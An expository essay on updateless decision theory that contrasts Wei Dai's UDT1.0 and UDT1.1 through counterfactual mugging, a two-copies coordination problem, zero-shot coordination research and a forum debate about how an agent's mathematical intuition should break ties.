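# Choosing single responses versus entire input-output maps in updateless decision theory

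## The two versions of updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Decision theory is the study of which option an agent should take, given what it believes and wants. In the usual picture, the agent first updates its beliefs to fit what it has observed, then picks the option that looks best by the updated beliefs. An updateless agent instead picks by the beliefs it held before it observed anything, and uses its observations only to work out which of its possible choices it is now making.

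In Dai's first version, UDT1.0 (called "UDT1" in the early posts), an agent that receives an input looks for the best output for that input. In UDT1.1, his February 2010 revision, the agent looks for the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, then gives the output which that mapping assigns to the input it received. The two versions lead to the same choice in many problems, and for some months Dai did not distinguish them.

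### Choosing before and after an observation

Both versions rank options by expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. To find an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. An option that yields a utility of 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of 3.

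An agent can use its probabilities from before or after an observation. If an urn holds five red and five white balls, then before anyone draws, the probability that the second ball will be red is 1/2. If the first ball turns out red, an agent that updates rules out every order of drawing that starts with a white ball, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and arrives at 4/9 for the second ball. The agent's beliefs before the observation are called its prior, and its beliefs after it are called its posterior.

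A policy, or input-output map, is a function that assigns a response to every input the agent might meet. With two possible inputs and two possible responses, there are four policies. Two of them give the same response to both inputs, and the other two give each input a different response. An agent that chooses its policy by the prior can still use evidence, because a policy can assign different responses to different observations.

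In ordinary problems it makes no difference whether an agent picks a policy by its prior or waits, updates and picks an act. Write P(o) for the prior probability of observation o, and V(o, a) for the expected utility of response a by the posterior that follows o. If the outcome after each observation depends only on the response to that observation, the prior expected utility of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ_o P(o) · V(o, f(o)).

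Each term contains only one of the policy's responses, so the agent can maximise the terms separately. Updating only divides a term by P(o), which does not change the best response. The equivalence fails when the outcome after one observation depends on what the agent would do after another.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a problem in which that happens. Omega, a being who predicts people's decisions and never lies, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay on tails. Paying now gains you nothing. Yet anyone asked before the toss would want to be someone who pays, since an even chance of winning $10,000 far outweighs an even chance of losing $100.

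Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that agents following either of the two best-known decision theories, causal and evidential decision theory, refuse once the coin has landed. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they bring about, and evidential decision theory ranks them by what they indicate. An agent that follows either theory can therefore want, before the toss, to bind itself against its own later choice.

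One remedy is for an agent to update its beliefs but still carry out a plan it chose in advance. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026), an essay that sorts decision theories by the separate questions they answer, calls such an agent "resolute". An updateless agent may behave the same way, but it doesn't need to have made a plan beforehand. It can meet Omega without warning, ask which response looks best according to its prior, and pay.

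### Dai's algorithm of 2009

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and a bit string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output string Y. To choose Y, it must work out what would happen if S returned Y on input X instead of some other string Z.

Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y, and someone who knows that program can trace the effects of Y through the rest of its run. Dai calls these the computational consequences of Y. The choice of Y can also affect a program that never calls S. Such a program might call a different subroutine, S′, that always gives the same output as S for the same input, so the choice of Y also settles what S′ returns for X. The link can also be looser. S′ might return only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on only some inputs.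 Dai calls this wider class logical consequences. A dependence of this kind, which holds because of what two computations compute and not because one causes the other, is a logical correlation.

No real agent can work out all the logical consequences of its outputs, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about them. He says that this is a placeholder and that how to reason under uncertainty about logic and mathematics is an open problem. Much of the later disagreement about UDT1.0 concerns what one may assume about this subroutine.

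Dai represents a physical universe as a world program, which is a program that contains S. The agent may not know which world program describes its universe, so it has a list of them, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over the ways they might all run. If what the agent wants in one world does not depend on what happens in another, this function reduces to a sum of each world program's probability times the utility of how that program runs. These probabilities are the agent's prior, and they stay fixed.

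The algorithm then goes as follows.

1. S receives the input X.
2. For each possible output Y, the mathematical intuition gives a probability distribution over the execution histories of all the world programs, on the supposition that S returns Y on X.
3. S computes the expected utility of Y from that distribution.
4. S returns the output with the highest expected utility.

The agent never discards a world in these steps. Some world programs may never call S with input X and may be logically independent of what S returns on it. Each of these programs adds the same amount to every output's score, so the agent can leave them out of the comparison without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. In the discussion under the post, Dai wrote that whatever input the AI sees, it "keeps using the original probabilities", an idea he credited to Nesov.

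It may seem that an agent like this could never learn anything. Dai's second example, which uses the urn with five red and five white balls, answers the worry. The AI must state a probability of red before each draw, and its utility is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the colours that actually came up. Suppose its input is the history "red". By the prior, "red, then red" has probability 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9, and "red, then white" has 5/10 × 5/9 = 5/18. In the other half of the cases the first ball is white, the AI never receives this input, and its answer to it changes nothing. It therefore picks the number r that maximises

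(2/9) · log r + (5/18) · log(1 − r),

and the maximum lies at r = 4/9. This is the updated probability, and the AI reached it without updating. Because the score here is a sum of terms that each contain one response, the equivalence described above holds.

### Counterfactual mugging with Dai's numbers

In Nesov's problem it does not hold. Dai turned the story into a short program, swapping the sides of the coin so that Omega asks for money on heads. The AI starts with a balance of 100. If the coin shows heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts 100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin shows tails, the program runs `Omega_Predict`, a subroutine that predicts what S would return on "heads", and adds 10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". Utility equals the final balance, and each side of the coin has weight one half.

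Suppose first that the prediction is always right. If S pays, the balance ends at 0 on heads and at 10,100 on tails, so paying has a prior expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100 = 5,050. If S refuses, the balance stays at 100 either way, so refusing has a prior expected utility of 100. An agent that had updated on "heads" would compare 0 with 100 and refuse.

Omega does not have to be perfect. Dai requires only that choosing to pay make a prediction of payment more likely "by a sufficiently large margin", and his payoffs determine that margin. Let p be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S would pay, and q the probability that it predicts payment if S would refuse. Paying is worth 50 + 5,000p and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000q, so the agent should pay whenever p exceeds q by more than 0.01, which requires a predictor only barely better than chance. However, the agent must believe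 that its output is connected to the prediction, and that belief comes from the mathematical intuition. If the intuition treated `Omega_Predict` as unrelated to S, p would equal q and the agent would keep its $100, even if it stuck to its prior.

### Two rules side by side

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote both versions down in a common notation. Let E be a sequence of execution histories, one for each world program, and let U(E) be its utility. For UDT1.0 the mathematical intuition is a function M of three arguments. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world programs run as E describes if the algorithm returns Y on input X. The algorithm receives X and computes, for every possible output Y,

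EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

and then returns the Y for which this number is highest.

UDT1.1 needs one more ingredient, a set of input-output maps that the algorithm might, for all it knows, be implementing. The mathematical intuition now takes two arguments. M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs run as E describes if the algorithm implements the map f. The expected utility of a map is

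EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E).

The algorithm finds the map with the highest EU(f) and, on receiving X, returns the output which that map assigns to X.

The input X appears on both sides of the first formula and nowhere in the second. A UDT1.0 agent does a fresh calculation for each input it receives, and no step compares its answers to different inputs. A UDT1.1 agent can do the whole calculation before any input arrives. McAllister notes that if it remembers the winning map, it never has to compute another expected utility. But it has to search through many more options, because the number of maps grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

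Demski and colleagues give a more recent formulation that brings the two rules even closer together. Write π for the agent's own policy, o for its current observation, u for utility and E_p for an expectation taken with the prior p. UDT1.0 picks

π(o) = the action a that maximises E_p(u | π(o) = a),

while UDT1.1 picks

π = the policy f that maximises E_p(u | π = f).

The vertical bar means "on the supposition that". Both lines use the prior, and they differ only in whether the agent supposes something about one entry in its policy or about all of them. (Both are also circular, since π stands on each side. Demski and colleagues note that a quine, a program that can refer to its own source code, gets around this.)

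The difference between the two versions doesn't matter in counterfactual mugging. There are two world programs, one per side of the coin, and U(E) is the average of their final balances. With a perfect Omega, M puts all its probability on the balances 0 and 10,100 if S pays, and on 100 and 100 if S refuses. The only input on which anyone runs or predicts S is "heads", so a map from inputs to outputs is a choice of one output. EU(f) and EU_X(Y) therefore take the same values, 5,050 for paying and 100 for refusing, and both versions pay. Adding a second input, "tails", on which the agent's output has no effect would give four maps, two worth 5,050 and two worth 100. Both of the better maps pay on heads.

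The agent already does no updating in UDT1.0, and this leads it to pay Omega. UDT1.1 adds policy selection, the step from choosing a single output Y to choosing an entire input-output map f. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) lists policy selection and logical counterfactuals as two recent insights into decision theory. Logical counterfactuals concern what would be the case if a fixed computation had a different output. M handles these, and UDT1.1 relies on it as heavily as UDT1.0 does. An agent that optimises whole maps but sees no link between its map and Omega's prediction will still refuse to pay.

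### Three ways to read the first version

Dai's description of UDT1.0 allows, but does not require, the common reading that the rule varies one response while holding all the others fixed. Several of the disputes about the revision depend on which reading the parties have in mind.

The trouble starts when a world program calls S on more than one input. The utility then depends on the current output Y and also on the agent's responses to the other inputs, which can be bundled together as g. A UDT1.0 agent has not chosen g, so it has to have beliefs about it. If those beliefs are coherent, its calculation breaks down into

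EU_X(Y) = Σ_g Q(g | Y) · EU(Y, g),

where EU(Y, g) is the expected utility of the whole map made up of Y and g, and Q(g | Y) is the probability the agent gives to g on the supposition that it returns Y. In other words, UDT1.0 averages over the agent's other responses where UDT1.1 maximises over them. The formulas do not settle how Q should behave.

On the fixed-responses reading, Q does not depend on Y. The agent's expectation about what it does on other inputs stays the same whichever output it is considering now. For example, if it thinks there is a 70% chance that it would answer "yes" to another input, it keeps that estimate whether it is considering "yes" or "no" for the current input.

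On the correlation reading, Q may depend on Y because the same algorithm produces all the responses, so what it does here can be evidence about what it does elsewhere. The 70% might become 95% if we suppose that the agent answers "yes" now, and 10% if we suppose that it answers "no". Dai's text fits this reading better, since it explicitly gives an output logical consequences for other computations, including ones that match S only on some inputs. In the formula of Demski and colleagues, the choice of reading depends on the prior p. Supposing one response changes the probabilities of the others if the responses are correlated under p, but not if they are independent.

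The proof-based reading has no Q. The agent searches for provable statements of the form "if I respond with Y to input X, utility is u" and takes the response with the highest u that it finds. (The corresponding UDT1.1 agent looks for proofs about whole maps.) When the utility depends on g as well as on Y, the agent can prove such a statement only if it can also prove enough about g to determine the utility. This reading is the strictest and the easiest to reason about, since the agent can't rely on a lucky intuition, but it is also the most brittle. In counterfactual mugging, the proof-based agent pays if it can prove that `Omega_Predict` returns whatever S returns on "heads". If it merely has good reason to think so, it has no proof to act on, whereas an agent that used probabilities would need an edge of only one percentage point to pay.

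In the terms of *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, these are differences in the supposition rule, which specifies what the agent supposes to be different when it considers an option, what it holds fixed, and what it allows to vary along with the supposition. The rule has less to specify in UDT1.1, because supposing an entire map settles all of the agent's own responses, so M only has to determine how the worlds would run.

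Dai had been relying on the correlations, but his 2009 post already hints at the search over whole maps. For the urn, he suggested that S could generate many random functions from histories to predictions and compute the average score of each to find a good one, a crude way of optimising a complete policy. In the comments he considered an algorithm that would work out what "giant lookup table" its creator would have written, given unlimited time and computing power, with an optimal output for every input, and then return the entry for X. He treated that as a separate proposal and wondered how it was related to the updateless one. In the same discussion, Nesov described his own approach as ordinary expectation maximisation applied to the choice of a whole strategy.

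When Dai introduced UDT1.1 the following February, he said that he had often worked through examples by finding the best overall function and reading off its answer, although his official algorithm optimised a single output. He had assumed that optimising the function "would somehow fall out of" optimising single outputs, because UDT1.0 accounts for logical correlations between instances of the agent. He changed his mind because of an apparent counterexample in which two copies of an agent receive different inputs and do well only if they give different outputs.

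## Two copies that must choose differently

In Dai's counterexample, Omega tells you that you have just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Your number is 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. If their choices differ, each copy gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The algorithm S takes the number as input and outputs the letter. One world program calls S twice, once on each number, and pays both copies if S(1) and S(2) differ. The copies always receive equal amounts, so this is a common-payoff game, in which all players get the same utility in every outcome.

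People don't find the problem hard. In the discussion, one commenter matched A with 1 and B with 2, guessed that a copy would think of the same matching, and chose A. Dai replied that this missed his point. He wanted an algorithm that could handle this problem and every other problem it might face, and he was asking whether considering logical correlation was enough to produce one.

Correlation had looked powerful because the favourite examples reward copies for acting alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Soares and Fallenstein set up between two identical deterministic agents, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. An agent that knows its twin must act as it does compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. In Dai's problem, the copies must instead act differently from each other.

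### Why the first version fails

When UDT1.0 receives input 1, it considers outputs A and B and works out what each would imply about S(2). Dai discusses two possibilities.

Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B then implies S(2) = B. The copies choose the same letter whatever happens, and each gets $0.

Now suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both outputs appear to earn $10, so the agent is indifferent and might as well return A. But the copy with the number 2 reasons the same way and also returns A. Each gets $0 again.

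Both halves of the argument assume that whatever choosing A would imply about the other copy, choosing B would imply the same thing with the letters swapped. The second half also assumes that the copies break ties the same way, whichever number they hold. The agent's beliefs are wrong only in the second half, where it expects $10 and gets nothing. In the first half, it is right about the other copy but can't use that knowledge.

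Dai treats the implication as all or nothing, but the argument also works with probabilities. Let m be the probability that the other copy's letter matches this one's. Under the symmetry premise, m is the same for both letters, so

EU₁(A) = EU₁(B) = 10 · (1 − m).

The two outputs tie for every value of m, so the choice depends on how S breaks ties. A rule such as "take the first letter in the alphabet" gives A on both inputs.

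The copies can only succeed if the calculation for input 1 differs in some way from the calculation for input 2. Dropping the symmetry between the letters isn't enough. Suppose each copy holds the other's response fixed and thinks the other will choose A with probability 0.7. Choosing A is then worth $3 and choosing B is worth $7, so both copies choose B and get nothing.

One commenter rejected Dai's appeal to symmetry, arguing roughly that being given a 1 is a different situation from being given a 2. The formalism does let the mathematical intuition treat the two numbers differently, and a UDT1.0 agent with suitable beliefs would win the $10, but the rule itself does not supply those beliefs. LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the problem as the agent's failure to coordinate with itself.

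### The four maps

UDT1.1 compares the four complete maps from numbers to letters.

| Map | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ | A | A | $0 |
| f₂ | B | B | $0 |
| f₃ | A | B | $10 |
| f₄ | B | A | $10 |

The maps f₃ and f₄ tie for first place. Suppose S breaks the tie by taking whichever comes first in the list. Both copies then select f₃ and look up their inputs in it. The copy with the number 1 returns A and the copy with the number 2 returns B, so each gets $10.

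The copies select the same map because the search does not use the number, and two runs of the same deterministic code on the same problem must give the same result.

Under both UDT1.0 and UDT1.1, the copies face a tie and break it the same way. In UDT1.0, they choose between letters after receiving their inputs, so they choose the same letter. The tie in UDT1.1 is between input-output maps, and the map both copies choose can still assign different letters to their different inputs.

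*Functional Side Effects*, a later forum post, objects that in UDT1.1, S(1) acts as though it had complete control over the output of S(2). The post grants that this seems fair in Dai's example but doubts that it is fair in general. It prefers UDT1.0 with a wider view of consequences, in which the agent would look for a way of returning A that has the "side effect" of making the other copy return B. Running the UDT1.1 algorithm might be one such way.

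A commenter replied that neither copy has to assume control over the other. In the commenter's example, the agent receives its number but stores it unread, chooses a map, and only then looks at the number. Both copies do this, so they choose the same map, and whether one "controls" the other is a matter of language. The post's writer answered that in Dai's story the agent hears its number before it learns what the experiment is. The two then agreed to define the input as whatever the agent has not yet received or processed, and to count anything it has already taken in as part of its decision procedure.

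Under that definition, the fix is guaranteed to work only if neither copy has processed its number in a way that changes how it ranks the maps. Otherwise, the two copies are no longer running the same calculation and may select different maps.

### Breaking the tie in the same way

Dai called the fix straightforward when all agents have the same source code and preferences. Shared preferences make both copies rank f₃ and f₄ at the top, but neither those preferences nor McAllister's formal statement of UDT1.1 determines which of the two to take.

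The choice between f₃ and f₄ is arbitrary, but both copies must choose the same one. If copy 1 uses f₃ and copy 2 uses f₄, both return A, and if they swap maps, both return B. So if two agents each choose one of these maps, and their choices match with probability c, each has an expected payoff of $10c. Agents who chose by private, independent coin flips would match half the time and expect $5 each, even though both had correctly worked out which maps were best.

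Exact copies don't have this problem, because the rule for breaking ties is part of the code they share. Several commenters asked what would happen if the agents didn't share code. The labels 1, 2, A and B have a familiar order, which makes f₃ look like the natural choice. But if Omega had marked one agent with a spade and the other with a club, agents with different source code might represent the symbols differently, and neither could be sure that the other sorted them the same way.

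One commenter suggested alphabetical order, which puts clubs before spades. Another thought that spades conventionally come first, and a third found plenty of web pages listing the suits in either direction. Alphabetical order doesn't help if the other agent uses a different alphabet. Omega could also present the options to the two copies in different orders, so that "take the first one mentioned" would give each a different option.

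These objections don't apply to Dai's case of copies with the same code, as long as both copies recognise the labels and order them the same way. But they show how heavily the copies' coordination depends on their shared code. Two strangers could also coordinate by talking beforehand or reading each other's source code, but then they would be relying on more than the knowledge that both want the $10.

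Machine learning researchers have run into the same difficulty with agents that train separately and then have to work together. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, study agents that share a learning algorithm but have no common labels for their actions. In one example, two agents each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Without labels the nine look alike, so agents that each picked one of the nine at random would match only one time in nine. The tenth lever is unique, so both agents can identify it and score 0.9. Dai's problem has no such unique option, because both winning maps pay $10.

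Other-play, an earlier algorithm, deals with the levers by training agents to do well however the actions are relabeled. Treutlein and colleagues found a game in which this isn't enough. In each of two rounds, two agents each pull one of two levers, scoring 1 if they match and −1 otherwise. Each sees the other's first choice before the second round. They can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can secure a second match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't, they guess again.

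Repeating and switching are equally good under other-play, with an expected total of 0.5. But if one agent repeats while the other switches, every match in the first round guarantees a miss in the second, and the expected total falls to −0.5. In the experiments, some training runs of other-play learned to repeat and others learned to switch, and agents from different runs were often incompatible.

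The remedy was a shared rule for breaking ties. Each side trains up to 32 candidate policies, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores come from a neural network with random weights, which both sides generate from the same fixed seed. They serve only to make both sides prefer the same policy and are unrelated to how good it is. With this rule, agents from separate runs came close to the best possible result, and Treutlein and colleagues proved that the method is optimal for the problem as they had formalised it.

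They then argued that this counts against the formalisation. Research on coordination without joint training is meant to avoid arbitrary conventions, and a common random seed is one. Such a convention is acceptable if a central authority can give everyone the same rule, or if the agents share a natural bias, for instance towards simpler plans, which would favour repeating over switching. Otherwise somebody has to settle the rule in advance. In Dai's problem the copying has already done this, because both agents get the same rule as part of their code.

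### Flipping a coin

Agents that can't count on a shared rule can still randomise. If each chooses A with probability p, independently of the other, their letters differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2, so a fair coin gives each agent an expected $5.

The coins must be independent. If two exact copies in identical surroundings used the same pseudorandom generator with the same seed, they would get the same letter and win nothing.

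Hofstadter (1985) reached this kind of answer for an older puzzle, the Platonia dilemma. Twenty people may each send a telegram, and if exactly one person does, that person wins a prize. Hofstadter's players are "superrational", meaning that each expects the others, who are just as rational, to reach the same decision. But nobody wins if they all send a telegram or if none of them do. His solution is for each player to roll a die and send a telegram with probability 1/N, where N is the number of players. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is then (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which is about 38% for twenty players and approaches 1/e, just under 37%, as N grows.

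For two players the formula gives 1/2, the same chance of success that fair coins give in Dai's problem. The chances match because exactly one of two people sends a telegram when their choices differ. Dai's problem also numbers the copies, so each can use a different probability. If copy 1 chooses A with probability p₁ and copy 2 with probability p₂, their letters differ with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). This reaches 1 when one probability is 1 and the other is 0, so copies that can act on their different numbers don't need to randomize.

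Hofstadter also considers a player who rolls badly and is tempted to send the telegram anyway, since holding back means certain defeat. He answers that someone who would ignore a bad roll never really decided to abide by the die. The decision covers every face of the die, including the losing ones, so it amounts to choosing a small policy. The two copies face no such temptation after a coin flip, because if the other copy is also flipping a fair coin, A and B each have an even chance of winning.

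Letting UDT1.0 flip a fair coin as a third output improves its score in only one half of Dai's argument. The coin flip is worth $5 whatever the other copy does. An agent that expects its copy always to match it values A and B at $0 each and the coin at $5, so it flips the coin. An agent that expects its copy always to differ values either letter at $10, so it rejects the coin and gets nothing.

Following a convention can be better than flipping a coin even if the other agent may not share it. Suppose the other agent uses the obvious ordering, 1 with A and 2 with B, with probability s, and otherwise picks a letter at random. Following the obvious ordering is then worth 10s + 5(1 − s) = 5 + 5s dollars, which is more than the $5 expected from the coin whenever s is above zero. The coin is better only if an agent that doesn't share the convention is likely to follow the opposite one.

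### When preferences differ

Dai had hoped that agents who pursue their own preferences and take logical correlations into account could reach an outcome that was "good and fair" to all of them. The two copies want exactly the same thing, so fairness isn't an issue between them, yet correlation alone still didn't secure them a good outcome. This led him to suspect that the general problem might have no solution of this kind.

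The argument gives that suspicion some support but doesn't settle it. It shows that a belief about how the copies' outputs are correlated can leave the agent with no reason to choose one letter over the other. UDT1.1 solves this by having the agent choose an input-output map that both copies can use, which depends on both copies ranking the maps in the same way.

*Functional Side Effects* has an example in which they don't. Suppose copy 1 will be terminated if the letters match, and copy 2 if they differ. Each of the four maps then leaves exactly one survivor, so an agent that cared equally about both copies would have no reason to prefer any of them. Taking the first in the list would give f₁, and copy 1 would be terminated. If copy 1 cares only about its own survival once it has read its number, it will want to return B instead. If copy 2 foresees this, it will also want to return B, which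 gives copy 1 a reason to go back to A. *Functional Side Effects* suggests choosing at random here, so that the other copy can't take advantage. A fair coin gives each copy an even chance of surviving, whatever the other does.

The commenter who had defended UDT1.1 argued instead that an agent expecting its preferences to change when it reads its input has even more reason to choose a map first, because the later preferences are worse by its present standards. This is a good reason for an agent that can still make that choice, but it doesn't help two agents that wanted different things from the start, because they have no common standard for ranking the maps.

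For such agents, Dai thought it might be necessary to work from the top down, by specifying a fair way to merge their preferences and working out how to get them to join. One participant replied that this is easy when the agents can transfer utility to one another, although that solution doesn't come from logical correlation alone. He had given up on cases where they can't, because the literature offered many rival solutions and no clear winner.

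## Whether better beliefs about oneself would have been enough

Dai's symmetry argument assumes that a UDT1.0 agent has no beliefs that would usefully break the tie between the letters. Nesov and McAllister challenged this assumption in a 2010 forum discussion with Dai. If an agent had good enough beliefs about what it does on each input, perhaps it could win the $10 while still choosing single outputs.

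Nesov proposed that each copy choose only its own output and treat the other copy as part of its environment. He argued that an agent working from a complete description of the world automatically takes its own other actions into account, because the description includes them. Dai answered that UDT1.0 had worked this way, and that he had given it up because of the problem of the two copies.

Nesov thought Dai was wrong to assume symmetry and leave out probabilities. Dai had inferred "S(1) = B implies S(2) = A" from "S(1) = A implies S(2) = B", which doesn't follow in ordinary logic. S is a fixed program and returns only one letter on input 1. If that letter is A, then "S(1) = B" is false, and a false statement implies anything. An agent that can't work out which letter it will return has to assign probabilities to such implications, and these need not stay the same when A and B are swapped.

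Dai replied that something in the algorithm would have to treat the two cases differently, and he could find nothing in UDT1.0 that did. Nesov said the difference was in the mathematical intuition, because the inputs 1 and 2 are different and what an agent with limited resources manages to prove can depend on such details.

### An intuition function that wins

McAllister agreed with Nesov and constructed an example to support him, using the notation of his formal write-up. In the example, a single world program runs the algorithm twice, with input 1 in Run 1 and input 2 in Run 2. The program has four possible execution histories, and the utility of each is the sum of what the two copies win.

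| History | Run 1 returns | Run 2 returns | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | A | A | 0 |
| F | A | B | 20 |
| G | B | A | 20 |
| H | B | B | 0 |

For each input X and output Y, the intuition function M(X, Y, ·) must spread a total probability of one over these histories. It must also respect the output under consideration. M(1, B, E) has to be zero, for example, because Run 1 returns A in history E. McAllister then set

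M(1, A, F) = 1, M(1, B, H) = 1, M(2, A, E) = 1, M(2, B, F) = 1,

and made every other entry zero. With these numbers, the UDT1.0 rule gives

EU₁(A) = U(F) = 20 and EU₁(B) = U(H) = 0,

EU₂(A) = U(E) = 0 and EU₂(B) = U(F) = 20.

Run 1 returns A, Run 2 returns B, and history F follows. Each run expected a utility of 20 and got it. McAllister added that the predictions about the unchosen letters make sense too. If someone made Run 1 return B and changed nothing else, Run 2 would still return B, and the result would be H, as M predicts.

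So Dai's argument does not show that every UDT1.0 agent fails. But McAllister's agent wins without reasoning from logical correlation, so it doesn't resolve Dai's doubt about whether taking account of that correlation is enough to find the answer. Whichever letter it is considering, the agent in Run 1 expects Run 2 to return B, and the agent in Run 2 expects Run 1 to return A. McAllister's agent thus follows the fixed-responses reading of UDT1.0 and has correct beliefs about the responses it holds fixed.

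The beliefs don't have to be certain, but they must lean in compatible directions. Suppose Run 1 assigns probability b to Run 2's returning B, and Run 2 assigns probability a to Run 1's returning A, regardless of which output each is considering for itself. For Run 1, A is worth 20b and B is worth 20(1 − b), so it returns A if b is above one half. By the same calculation, Run 2 returns B if a is above one half. If a and b are both 0.51, the runs win the full prize. If b is 0.51 and a is 0.49, both runs return A and get nothing.

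### The charge of cheating

Although the construction supported Nesov's side, he called it "cheating". He said McAllister had picked the strategies he wanted and then written them into the mathematical intuition as if they had been there from the start.

McAllister replied that Dai had never explained where the mathematical intuition comes from either. He was offering an existence proof. One could build an agent with this intuition function, and it would be a UDT1.0 agent that behaves correctly in Dai's problem, so finding a successful agent didn't require UDT1.1.

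Nesov answered that the method proves too much. Adjusting the intuition can make an agent take any available action, so one can "prove" that some agent does well in any given problem, or that some agent does as badly as possible. A small change to McAllister's own function shows this. If we keep the entries for Run 1 but set M(2, A, G) = 1 and M(2, B, H) = 1, Run 2 predicts that Run 1 will return B. The new function still respects the output under consideration and adds up to one where it should. Run 2 now returns A because it predicts a payoff of 20, Run 1 returns A as before, and they get nothing.

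McAllister then looked for conditions that would pick out the winning functions without mentioning the right answer. He suggested three.

- Certainty: for each input and output, M puts all its probability on one history.
- Accuracy: each run gets the utility it expects from the letter it returns.
- Counterfactual accuracy: if someone forced one run to return a different letter and left the rest alone, the history that followed would be the one M predicted for that letter.

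M has sixteen entries. Eight must be zero because they contradict the output under consideration. The other eight form four pairs that each add up to one, so requiring certainty leaves sixteen possible functions. McAllister checked them case by case, but a shorter argument gives the same result. Accuracy and counterfactual accuracy together require each run to predict the letter that the other run actually returns, whichever letter it is considering for itself. Each run then returns the opposite of the letter it predicts. Only two of the sixteen functions meet these requirements, one leading to F and the other to G, and both win.

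Without the last two conditions, the result is much less favourable. Suppose S breaks ties by returning A. A run then returns B only if it is certain that the other copy returns A regardless. Each of the other three possible beliefs makes it return A, either outright or through the tie-break. The runs' outputs therefore differ under 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 of the sixteen functions and match under the other ten, including both of Dai's symmetric cases. Four of the six winning functions give one run a false belief about the other, and in two of these four, that run wrongly expects to get nothing.

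### Which of the two functions?

McAllister's conditions improve on picking a function because it wins, but they still leave two functions. Nesov asked which of them the agent would have. If neither is better, he saw no reason to demand certainty. An intuition that couldn't predict the outcome ought to be uncertain. If each run assigned even odds to the other copy choosing A or B, both letters would be worth 10, and the tie would bring back Dai's problem.

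McAllister answered that whoever builds the agent needs a further rule for choosing between the two functions, and that alphabetical order would do in this game. This puts the builder in the same position as a UDT1.1 agent choosing between two equally good maps, because either will do as long as both copies get the same one.

Nesov objected that the builder can't choose the intuition's answer about a particular game. The builder chooses a general algorithm, which gives better answers with more computing power, and that algorithm produces M. The algorithm could be certain about the two copies only if it had inferred what they do, and Nesov couldn't see how it could infer that from the problem as stated. He allowed that it might have enough information to slightly favor one option over another, which might be enough to solve the problem.

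I think Nesov is right that a solution would have Run 1 return A if Run 2 will return B, and Run 2 return B if Run 1 will return A. But each copy's choice would be equally justified by the other's if Run 1 returned B and Run 2 returned A, so neither copy can tell which arrangement they are in by predicting the other correctly.

Something else has to settle that, and UDT1.0 does not say what.

Dai wasn't sure that McAllister had met Nesov's objection, and he asked whether the approach could handle agents with different preferences. He gave the example of a game between two agents who differ only in their preferences and can't randomise. Each chooses C or D, and they get nothing if they make the same choice. If they choose differently, the one who chose D gets 5 and the other gets 4. Extended to this game, McAllister's conditions again leave two possibilities, one for each way of choosing differently.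 This time each agent prefers a different one, so using alphabetical order would arbitrarily give one of them the better outcome.

Dai also wanted the same reasoning to give the right answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where he set the payoffs at 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 and 0 if one defects on the other. Counterfactual accuracy causes trouble here if each agent must hold the other's choice fixed while considering its own. Defecting then yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so both defect. The condition that helps the two copies would remove the correlation that lets similar agents cooperate. McAllister had not claimed that the condition works in general. He suspected that other problems would need something far more subtle, and said he wouldn't be surprised by a game in which the condition ruled out every winning UDT1.0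 agent.

Nesov still expected that the copies could solve their problem locally. He granted that an agent choosing before the observation has a simple solution, since its one choice governs both copies. But two agents with nothing in common could face the same coordination problem, and imagining an earlier self that chose for both would not help them. He expected that problem to have a solution too, though he had no worked example.

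### What the second version still assumes

UDT1.1 has its own mathematical intuition, M(f, E), so McAllister's point about unexplained foundations applies to it too. McAllister notes that the intuition needs only enough knowledge of the world programs to assign probabilities to their execution histories, not full access to their source code.

In the problem of the two copies, UDT1.1 requires very little of the intuition. There are four maps and four histories, so M(f, E) also has sixteen entries. Each map specifies what both runs return, which determines the history. For instance, the map that assigns A to 1 and B to 2 must lead to F. Requiring the intuition to be consistent with the map under consideration therefore fixes all sixteen entries, whereas the corresponding requirement in UDT1.0 fixes only eight. Given a shared rule for breaking ties, every UDT1.1 agent that meets this requirement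 wins, while only some UDT1.0 agents do.

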